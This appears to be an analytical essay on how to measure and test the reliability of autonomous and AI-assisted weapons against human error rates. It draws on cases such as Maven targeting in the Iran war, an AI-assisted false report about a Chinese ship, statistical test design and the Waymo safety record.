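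Friendly-fire losses can rise when software improves a drone's steering but not the identification of targets. Suppose pilots send out 1,000 drones and aim 50 of them at their own side's vehicles by mistake. If 30 percent of drones hit what the pilot chose, 15 friendly vehicles are hit. If software raises the hit rate to 70 percent, the number is 35. Hits on enemy vehicles also rise, from 285 to 665. Friendly vehicles remain 5 percent of all hits because the pilots are no better at telling friend from enemy.

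A hit rate could also hide misidentifications. If a drone destroys a friendly truck, the attack counts as a success unless someone later finds out whose truck it was. Measuring identification accuracy in Ukraine would require checking which side owned what drones struck, and recording the friendly vehicles that pilots or software examined but did not attack.

A hit rate does not capture all the dangers seen by the people who build these weapons. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer with front-line experience thought an American strike on a school in Iran had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's testimony is informed, but it provides no rates.

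### Faster targeting in the war with Iran

Most of the newer figures about Maven measure speed. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which Just Security describes as ten times what they could process before Maven. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterward.

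The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn statement for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI that a government version of the company's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. This shows how deeply the military has built chatbots into its targeting, but the figures do not measure how many of the targets were correct.

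A system that processes targets faster makes more mistakes even if its accuracy stays the same. If 1 percent of its targets are wrong, it produces 10 wrong targets a day when it processes 1,000 and 50 when it processes 5,000. To keep the daily number of wrong targets from growing, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2 percent, or reviewers would have to catch 40 more wrong targets a day.

Reviewers would have little time to check each target. If Maven processes 5,000 targets a day, a new one arrives every 17 seconds, and ten teams working around the clock would have just under three minutes for each. Reviewers may have more time in practice, because not every target leads to a strike. Still, witnesses at a congressional hearing in September raised the same concern, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting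 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, and killed more than 120 children. A UN mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Iran (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Because the US military was using AI to choose targets on a large scale, many people at first suspected that AI had picked the school.

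The public evidence points mainly to outdated records. The US had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. The imagery they used was seven years old.

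*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human intelligence work for the strike. They said that the site probably came from a target list the US had compiled over decades, and that the military was using AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed sites it had already identified.

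Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. Software that compared old images with new ones, or checked the address online, might well have flagged the school if someone had asked for that check. Software that took the database entry as correct would have made the same mistake more quickly.

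It is unclear whether anyone requested a computer comparison of the images, or whether the command carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. According to Just Security, later reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. AI may also have contributed indirectly if the number of targets left reviewers less time for each.

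For now, the Minab strike should not count as an AI identification error or as evidence that the AI was accurate. It also cannot provide an error rate. One wrong target among the first 1,000 would be 0.1 percent only if the other 999 were right, and the same UN inquiry covers strikes in Lamerd, another Iranian town.

The old database entry suggests a problem for autonomous weapons that rely on records of friendly positions. The entry for the school was wrong for years before anyone acted on it. Friendly troops move every few hours, so a record of their positions can become dangerously out of date within a day.

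### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed that AI had helped to produce a false intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts what four sources told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials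 looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

The second use of AI added no evidence, but it put the error in a report format that readers were used to trusting. A commander who saw the report could easily have believed that an analyst had weighed several sources and reached a conclusion, when most of it rested on one chatbot's answer.

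This case differs from friendly fire because the error concerned the ship's cargo rather than its identity, and the plan was only to board the ship. But as in the friendly-fire cases, one wrong label nearly led to the use of force. An autonomous weapon that took its list of hostile ships from such a report could identify the listed ship perfectly and still attack it for no good reason.

Human review worked in this case, although very late. This is some evidence for keeping people in the process when there is time to check. People had at least hours here, whereas a Patriot crew may have seconds. One near miss is not enough to calculate an error rate, which would require knowing how many reports analysts wrote with AI and how many of those were false. These figures would be hard to collect because military organizations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the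 systems' output.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, February 26, 2026). He was writing about the company's contract with the Pentagon.

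Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its objection to autonomous weapons was not permanent. Amodei acknowledged that they might prove critical to national defense, supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, an offer he wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted.

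The Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers agree to "any lawful use" of their products. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a supply-chain risk, and invoke a law that could force Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Just Security reports that after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon applied the label and signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The Pentagon also called for Anthropic's technology to be removed from military operations within six months, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*.

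Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Claude was helping to flag potential targets in Iran for commanders during the same period. Commanders still had to approve the strikes, so this does not contradict Amodei's position. But it means the practical difference between the two sides depended heavily on how carefully people checked the software's suggestions.

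Neither side named an error rate. Amodei's statement is a judgment by people who know the models well, but it includes no test results that outsiders could check. It also applies only to general-purpose models as of February 2026, not to later models or to specialized software such as a missile battery's tracking program or a classifier trained only on pictures of vehicles.

Amodei wrote that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that trained troops show every day. This seems to set a human baseline, but he did not specify which troops, which job or how many mistakes they make.

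The Pentagon's demand was about who decides how to use the technology. "Lawful" is not a reliability standard, because a weapon can be lawful to use and still hit friendly forces too often.

The two sides could therefore have agreed about a model's performance and still disagreed about whether to use it. Suppose a joint test had found that a model wrongly labeled 1 in 1,000 friendly vehicles as hostile. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the Pentagon's demand indicates whether that error rate would be low enough to use the model.

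## How a system could be shown to meet the bar

Once a government has chosen a maximum error rate, testers have to show that a weapon stays below it. To show fewer than one false engagement in 1,000 friendly encounters, they need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake. To show that a weapon does better than Patriot's 2003 rate of one in 20,500 friendly flights, they need about 61,500. Armed forces could collect that many encounters for some weapons, but making the encounters resemble the war in which the weapon will fight is much harder.

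### How long a clean record has to be

Let p be the chance that a weapon wrongly fires in one friendly encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the error rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that rate is close to:

p = 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n test encounters without friendly fire, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true friendly-fire rate is below about 3/n. So 300 such encounters support a claim of less than 1 percent, and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1 percent.

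A test that allows no mistakes will often fail weapons that meet the bar. If the bar is one error in 1,000 encounters, a weapon that errs once in 2,000 is twice as good as required, but it would get through 3,000 encounters without a mistake only about 22 percent of the time. To pass four times in five, it would have to be about 13 times better than the bar. Testers can make the test fairer by running more encounters and allowing a few mistakes.

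| Mistakes allowed | Encounters needed for a 1-in-1,000 bar | Chance that a weapon twice as good passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% |

A weapon exactly at the bar has a 5 percent chance of passing any one of these tests, provided testers choose which test to use before they start. Suppose instead that they plan for 3,000 encounters with no mistakes, but extend the test to 4,700 if they see one mistake, because the longer test allows one. A weapon exactly at the bar would then have a 7.6 percent chance of passing overall, and a higher chance if they were willing to keep extending the test.

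### Measuring the crews as well

If the bar is a human error rate, testers have to measure that too. Suppose crews wrongly fire in 1 percent of friendly encounters and the weapon in 0.5 percent. With h for the human rate and m for the machine's, the number of encounters that each side needs is about:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [h(1 − h) + m(1 − m)] ÷ (h − m)²

The 1.645 gives a weapon no better than the crews at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The 0.842 gives a weapon that is this much better an 80 percent chance of passing, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The test therefore needs about 3,700 encounters each for the crews and the weapon, in which testers would expect about 37 mistakes by the crews and 18 by the weapon.

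If testers already knew that the human rate was exactly 1 percent, they would need only about 2,000 encounters, all with the weapon. Most of the 7,400 encounters are needed because the human rate has not been measured before.

The number of encounters needed rises quickly when mistakes are rare or the difference in error rates is small. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.05 percent from one of 0.1 percent takes about 37,000 encounters for the weapon and the same number for people. Distinguishing 0.9 percent from 1 percent takes about 116,000 each. A weapon only slightly better than people may be worth having, but testers will rarely be able to prove that it is better.

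### No worse by more than a set margin

Senator Slotkin's bill would require only that a weapon's error rate not exceed the human rate. Testers can't prove even this about a weapon that errs exactly as often as people, since any finite test leaves some chance that it is slightly worse. Medical researchers have the same problem when a new drug is cheaper than an old one and only needs to work about as well. They decide in advance how much worse the new drug may be, then test whether it stays within that margin.

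Testers of a weapon start from the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the crews' by at least the margin. They reject this, and the weapon passes, only if the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the difference is smaller than the margin. Suppose the crews err in 1 percent of encounters and the margin is half a percentage point. If the weapon's true error rate is also 1 percent, testers need about 4,900 encounters each for the weapon and the crews to give it an 80 percent chance of passing. If its true rate is 0.5 percent, they need about 900 each for the same chance.

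Failing to find a statistically significant difference between the weapon and human crews does not show that they are equally reliable, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. If crews made 3 mistakes in 300 encounters and the weapon made 6 in 300, the difference would not be statistically significant. A developer might then describe the two as equivalent, although the weapon's error rate could plausibly be 2.6 percentage points higher.

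Commanders and governments should set the margin, as they should the threshold for firing. A margin of half a percentage point allows up to 50 extra false engagements in every 10,000 friendly encounters. If crews made mistakes in only 0.1 percent of encounters, that margin would allow a weapon with almost six times the human error rate, so a limit such as "no more than 1.5 times the human rate" is safer. Testers also have to compare every version of the weapon with the human baseline, not with the previous version. Otherwise five updates, each half a point worse than the last, could raise the error rate from 1 percent to 3.5 percent without failing a test.

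### Why trials count for less than their number

All of this arithmetic assumes that encounters are independent, but testers tend to reuse scenes. Suppose they collect 3,000 error-free trials by running 100 scenes 30 times each. If the software always reacts to a scene in the same way, those trials count as only 100 encounters, which supports a claim that the error rate is below 3 percent.

Repeating a scene usually adds some information, because light, weather and sensor noise vary. Statisticians use a number ρ, between 0 and 1, to measure how similar the results within a scene are, and divide the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per scene. With 30 runs per scene and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 770 independent ones, and the claim weakens to 0.4 percent. With the same ρ, a thousand scenes run three times each would count as 2,500.

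Test ranges also contain fewer surprises than battlefields. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, points to image-recognition software that failed on a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions. Overturned vehicles, rare on roads, are common in war. Image recognition has since improved, but engineers still lack a reliable way to predict which untested scene will cause a mistake, which was the essay's broader complaint.

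Under the essay's proposal, autonomous weapons could attack fixed, well-mapped targets now, but would have to be proven much better than people before attacking moving ones. That is a sensible way to decide where to focus testing, although testing the weapon alone misses mistakes made earlier. In 1999 an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because the CIA had supplied coordinates about 500 yards from the intended warehouse. The bomb went where its crew sent it, so more bomb trials would not have exposed the mapping error.

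Random trials can understate how often a system will fail in combat, because an enemy can choose the situations it faces. A fault that appears in one random encounter in 100,000 has a 97 percent chance of staying hidden through 3,000 trials, but an enemy who learns how to trigger it can do so repeatedly. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, who worked on autonomy for the US Joint Staff, warned that operators were finding it increasingly difficult to predict how a system would perform against an adaptive adversary. He also thought that machines were easier to deceive than people in some ways, because they lack the common sense to recognize faulty data.

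Software updates can invalidate earlier test results. If a weapon meets 1,000 friendly aircraft a week, collecting 61,500 encounters takes 14 months. If the developer changes the software every month, no version is in use long enough to complete the test. U.S. Senator Kelly's bill would require a retest after a "significant" update but does not define the term. A practical rule would be to replay all the recorded encounters through each new version and treat the update as significant if any decision to fire changes. This would catch errors that the update introduces in recorded encounters, but it cannot show how the new version handles situations that nobody has recorded.

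### What each kind of test can establish

Testers can simulate millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage. Simulation is very good at finding mistakes but is much weaker evidence that mistakes are rare, because a million runs without a mistake show an error rate below 3 in a million only for the simulated world. If the programmers never modeled interference between neighboring radars, the simulator will never produce the false missile tracks that Patriot crews saw in 2003. Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of live trials before they run them.

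Testers could also recreate past accidents, such as the Black Hawk shootdown, and see whether the software fires. A perfect score would be encouraging but would not show that the weapon is more reliable than people. The sample contains only cases that people got wrong, so their score is zero, and it leaves out cases that people got right and the machine might get wrong.

Live exercises add real sensors, dust, heat and radio trouble. Testers can count mistakes without anyone dying by recording each launch command with the launcher disconnected, or by using the laser equipment at the Army's training centers. Kelly's bill would put autonomous systems into exercises at those centers. The main drawbacks are that exercises are expensive and that the same few vehicle types cross the same familiar ground. The human participants also know that no one is trying to kill them, which probably makes them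 more careful than they would be in combat.

In adversarial testing, an independent team tries to make the weapon fail by jamming it, feeding it false signals or disguising vehicles. This shows what can go wrong but gives no error rate, because the team doesn't choose its attacks at random. If the team finds no faults, that may just mean it was not very good. Planting known faults in a copy of the software is one way to check. If the team finds 8 of 10, it has probably found most of the real faults of the same kind too.

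The best way to observe a large number of encounters is to run the software silently beside human crews. It receives the same live data as a working battery and records when it would have fired, but it can't control the launcher. At the pace of coalition flights over Iraq in 2003, a system that could observe every flight would have reached its 61,500 friendly encounters in 45 days. If it also logged what the crews did, including each time they held fire, it would produce the human baseline that armed forces lack.

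Silent running provides little evidence about missed threats, because real enemies are scarce. A system that would have engaged all nine missiles that Patriot stopped in 2003 could still have a true missed-threat rate of up to 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testers therefore have to estimate that rate mainly from target drones and simulation. Silent running also cannot show what happens after a shot, when other aircraft scatter and debris clutters the radar.

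The last step is staged fielding, in which a force first lets the weapon fire in a few places where a mistake would do the least harm, then widens its use as encounters pass without mistakes. This is the only method with a real enemy and real consequences, but its early stages can catch only weapons that miss the bar by a wide margin. If the bar is one mistake per 1,000 friendly encounters, a weapon with five times that error rate has a 78 percent chance of making at least one mistake in the first 300. A weapon exactly at the bar has a 26 percent chance, so a start without mistakes doesn't show whether a weapon meets the bar or narrowly misses it.

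### The precedent of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of people trying to prove that a machine is safer than humans at a dangerous task. When Kalra and Paddock wrote *Driving to Safety* for the research organization RAND in 2016, crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. They calculated, by the same logic as the rule of 3 ÷ n, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

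Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing self-driving cars to be 20 percent safer than human drivers, with 80 percent statistical power, would take 11 billion miles of driving and about 500 years. Showing a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. They concluded that road tests alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale, and recommended simulation, pilot programs and rules that change as evidence arrives. They also suggested testing whether the cars are worse than human drivers by no more than a set margin.

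*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that estimates like RAND's use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula, and Kalra and Paddock themselves limit the approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures. But it matters for weapons, whose testers hope to see only a handful of mistakes. For a weapon that errs half as often as a 1-in-1,000 bar allows, testers would need about 12,400 encounters by RAND's approximation but about 19,400 by the exact calculation.

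Ten years later, the evidence for one company's cars is strong. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95 percent fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had in the same places. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

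Waymo got a clear answer with a small fraction of the billions of miles RAND estimated, partly because it counted injuries, which are far more common than deaths, and partly because its cars were much safer than human drivers. It still hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Weapon testers should likewise count every decision to fire on a friend, including those that hurt nobody. They will also need far fewer trials if the weapon is several times better than people, rather than slightly better.

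The choice of human baseline matters for cars too. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. An autonomous car with 3 per million miles would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. Waymo therefore adjusts its baseline for where its cars drive. It also corrects for the 32 percent of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. But its baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says there is too little data on miles driven to calculate a crash rate for attentive ones.

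The results are also limited to surface streets, leaving out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads. The results combine many software versions. Waymo acknowledges that splitting up the versions would leave too little data on each, and relies on separate checks before each release. It collects these checks in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Waymo does not treat the crash record as settling whether the cars are safe enough.

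Reliability is harder to show for weapons than for self-driving cars. The cars were tested for years, with a person at the wheel, on the streets where they would later work, but an army cannot test a weapon in its next war. Enemies will also try to make the weapon fail, whereas few people try to make a taxi crash. A car that cannot handle a situation can often slow down or get help from a remote employee. A weapon that waits may let a missile through, and jamming may cut it off from anyone who could help. Crashes get reported and cars record every mile, but a false engagement can go unnoticed if the shot misses or nobody identifies the dead. Waymo also publishes its crash list and mileage for outsiders to check, while the Pentagon is becoming less open to outside checks.

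### Who would run the tests

In the United States, the armed services test their own weapons under the oversight of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes his argument that the office did "redundant, nonessential" work and slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior officials answered that the Pentagon would lose an independent check.

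GAO's June 2026 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity. The remaining staff had to cover more programs, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Staff said weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

Civilian posts in GAO's tables total 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. A letter from lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) cites the same audit but gives a starting figure of 126, so the initial cut was either two-thirds or three-quarters. The office's oversight fell from 265 weapon programs to 173. According to the letter, it oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route to development and fielding. Staff told GAO that the services might use that route to avoid some tests, a particular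 worry for autonomous weapons because the Pentagon wants them quickly.

Funding for operational testing is also falling. The Department of War's budget tables, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), show $348.7 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal year 2025, $336.1 million in 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in 2027. The research and development total more than doubles over the same period, so the test office's share would fall from 24 cents of every $100 in 2025 to 3 cents in 2027. Unless Congress refuses the cut, it will take effect as Project Agincourt prepares the Autonomous Warfare Command.

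Budgets and job counts are imperfect measures of how well the services test, and Hegseth may be right that some of the testing office's work duplicated theirs. But a comparison with human crews needs statisticians, large samples and independence from the people who want the weapon. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would make the office responsible for checking autonomous weapons against adaptive adversaries, according to the Arms Control Association, so its workload may grow while its staff shrinks. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is no substitute, since it had filled only 3 of its 10 positions by February, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

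Outsiders will also find it harder to check the results. The lawmakers complain in their letter that the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Without public reports, outsiders would have to trust the department that bought a weapon when it claims the weapon makes fewer mistakes than people.

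### A test plan for one air defense battery

In this example, the Army wants to let a short-range missile battery fire without a person's approval. The battery guards one type of airfield against cruise missiles and attack drones. Friendly jets, helicopters and drones use the same airfields, so the battery encounters friendly aircraft every day at almost no extra cost. The numbers below are illustrative.

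Any launch command against something other than an enemy counts as a false engagement, whether or not a missile leaves the launcher. The developer freezes the software before the first test.

The human baseline comes from crews who now supervise the existing battery's software. They work in their usual control trailers and use their usual radios to talk to headquarters staff, who sometimes know things the crew does not. Their screens show recorded radar data from real flights, with some simulated changes. Crews work full shifts, some at night, with long dull stretches, and the only time limit is the target's approach. Testers record each launch and each decision to hold fire. The crews should be typical of those the Army would deploy, and their training should stay at its current level while the comparison is in use.

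The crews and the new software judge the same hard encounters with friendly aircraft, such as jets with dead transponders, aircraft returning off their planned route, and helicopters that arrive just after an attack. Suppose a small trial run suggests that crews wrongly fire in about 1 percent of these. The earlier formula then requires 3,700 independent encounters on each side. Because crews differ in skill, 90 decisions by one crew provide less information about the average error rate than 90 decisions by different crews. If crews' true error rates typically differ from the average by about one percentage point, 80 crews judging 90 encounters each would make 7,200 decisions, which provide as much information as about 3,800 independent ones. At 15 encounters per four-hour shift, four trailers running eight hours a day would finish in about 60 days.

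Each crew also faces 10 enemy aircraft or missiles, 800 in all. If crews and software both miss 5 percent, that is enough to show that the software misses at most 3 percentage points more than the crews do. One target in ten is an enemy, a far higher share than a real crew would see. This may make the crews too ready to fire, which would make the software look better by comparison. A few crews should work shifts with no enemies so that testers can measure the effect.

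| Stage | Amount of testing | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with crews | 7,200 hard friendly encounters and 800 enemy ones | Significantly fewer false engagements, and missed threats within the margin |
| Silent running at ten airfields | 97,000 ordinary friendly encounters | No more than one launch command |
| Adversarial testing | Two months, with planted faults | Every serious fault fixed, and the earlier stages repeated |
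| Limited live use | 1,000 passes by friendly drones | No false engagement |

If the crews made 72 mistakes in the comparison, the software would pass with 49 or fewer. Software with a true mistake rate of 0.5 percent would make about 36 and would pass nearly nine times in ten. Before removing the crew's veto, testers should run the same encounters with another group of crews supervising the new software, to see how many of its mistakes those crews stop.

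The silent stage tests the weapon on ordinary traffic. It uses Patriot's rate of one in 20,500 as a ceiling, though a government might want a stricter one. With 200 friendly passes a day at each airfield, ten airfields would supply 97,000 passes in about seven weeks. A weapon with an error rate one-tenth of the ceiling would pass the test 92 percent of the time. The same seven weeks would include about 11,700 hours of surveillance. If no false track triggered a launch command in that time, testers could claim a rate below one false launch command per 3,900 hours. Showing a rate below one per 21,600 hours, the rough estimate for Patriot in 2003, would take about nine months, so silent running should continue at some airfields after the weapon enters service.

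In the last stage the battery can fire real missiles, but only friendly drones fly within its range while it is in automatic mode. This is a hard test, because a friendly drone looks more like an attack drone than a jet does. If wartime conditions have raised the weapon's true error rate to one in 500, it has an 86 percent chance of shooting down at least one drone in the first 1,000 passes, before any aircrew has to fly past it.

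## Why equal average error rates can hide unequal risk

A battery that passed every stage of this test plan would have a well-measured average error rate, but the average doesn't show whether the mistakes would come one at a time or all together. A hundred gunners with the same error rate would often make different mistakes on different days, while a hundred copies of one program could all make the same mistake within minutes, which is called a common-mode failure.

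### One thousand weapons with the same average

Suppose a force sends out 1,000 autonomous weapons, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false engagement that destroys one friendly vehicle. The expected loss is one vehicle whether the weapons fail separately or together.

If they fail independently, the chance of losing exactly k vehicles is close to:

e⁻¹ ÷ k!

Adding this up for every k from ten upward gives about 1 in 10 million. If every mistake instead comes from a single flaw that triggers all the weapons at once, the force loses nothing 999 times out of 1,000 and loses 1,000 vehicles the other time. The last column of the table shows a mixed case, in which a tenth of each weapon's risk comes from a shared flaw.

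| | Independent errors | One shared flaw | One-tenth shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected losses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no losses | 37% | 99.9% | 41% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even the small shared part makes a loss of ten or more vehicles about a thousand times more likely. Combat experience may not reveal the danger either. Over 100 battles, the independent weapons would destroy about 100 friendly vehicles. The weapons with the shared flaw would have a 90 percent chance of destroying none, so they would usually look safer.

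Aircraft have had failures of this kind. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. Tests had not revealed the problem, and having eight jets instead of one gave no protection against it.

Current AI models also repeat their mistakes. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow paths through an image and answer with a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one language model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If ten drones running the same program all label a vehicle hostile, their agreement may add little evidence beyond one drone's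 label, although seeing the vehicle from different angles would help.

### Damage before anyone can step in

An average error rate also leaves out how much harm each failure does. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that risk depends on both how often a weapon fails and its "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person corrects the failure. Damage potential depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, firing speed and range, and on how long the correction takes. Because identical weapons probably share any software flaw, a force has to add up the damage potential of all the copies in use.

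A simple formula for the largest number of wrong shots is:

N × min(A, r × t)

N is the number of weapons, A the shots each carries, r the wrong shots each fires per minute, and t the minutes until someone stops them. Suppose 100 drones, each carrying six missiles, start firing at friendly vehicles once every two minutes. If commanders need ten minutes to understand what is happening and stop the drones, each drone fires five missiles, for a total of 500. If they need only two minutes, the total is 100.

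Scharre compares four weapons that could use the same software to find enemy radars. Two exist and two are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Human decision | Wrong targets it could hit before correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HARM, a missile that flies for about 4.5 minutes | Fire at a particular radar | One |
| Harpy, a munition that can search for over 2.5 hours | Send it to search an area | One, but over a wide area |
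| Drone that asks before firing | Approve each radar | One per approval |
| Fully autonomous drone | Send it on patrol | As many as it has missiles |

If the software misidentified friendly radars as enemy ones, the same error could destroy one radar or many. An operator who saw a HARM go astray could decide not to fire another. A Harpy operator could also stop launching, but might be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air.

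Scharre also argues that people kept the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 from becoming a mass killing of friendly aircrews, because they could see that something was wrong and halt the system. That is plausible, but nobody can know how many more aircraft an unsupervised Patriot would have shot down. The argument also mainly supports having a working off switch, which doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

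However, an off switch can be hard to guarantee. The Patriot crews could physically disable their equipment, but Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that a software "kill switch" works only if the radio link survives and the weapon still responds to commands.

### When conditions change for every copy at once

Weapons can fail together even without a hidden programming fault, because they often face the same difficult conditions. Suppose a machine and human crews both wrongly fire in 0.1 percent of friendly encounters, and a tenth of the test encounters happen at night. The machine's error rate is 0.05 percent by day and 0.55 percent at night, and the crews' is 0.09 percent by day and 0.19 percent at night. In a night battle with 1,000 friendly encounters, the machine would make 5.5 mistakes on average and the crews 1.9.

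Changes in lighting and weather can greatly affect image software. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Accuracy fell by up to 62.9 percent at night. The conditions most affected the detection of buses, the rarest of the four object types in the training images. A weapons developer would presumably include night images in training, but could still miss some other condition.

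A Dutch study is closer to the friendly-fire problem. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on similar pictures and 56.8 on camouflaged vehicles, using a measure that combines finding vehicles with naming them correctly. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still clearly visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90, but the score does not show how often the detector confused those two.

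Testing in one place may not even identify the best program. In *SULAND v2* (2026), the ranking of surface-landmine detectors changed with location and terrain, and larger models were not consistently more robust. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) warns that average accuracy can hide severe failures, and also reports the worst drop. Weapons testers should report the false-engagement rate separately for night, snow, camouflage and other important conditions.

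An enemy can also create the difficult conditions deliberately, by sending false signals, changing how objects look, or exploiting a weapon's predictable behavior. A trick that fools one copy of a weapon will probably fool the rest, so a larger fleet gives the enemy more reason to look for such a trick. Vehicle camouflage designed to fool a detector cut its score from 99.5 to 38.2 percent, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026). The experiment used edited pictures and an older type of detector, so a modern weapon might do better. Hiding a vehicle also mainly causes missed threats, not friendly fire.

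Unfamiliar conditions don't always favor people over newer models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted pictures in six artificial ways that models were unlikely to have seen in training. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human observers. But accuracy on distorted pictures of cats and chairs is weak evidence of accuracy on camouflaged tanks, and high average accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining errors would happen together.

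### People fail together too

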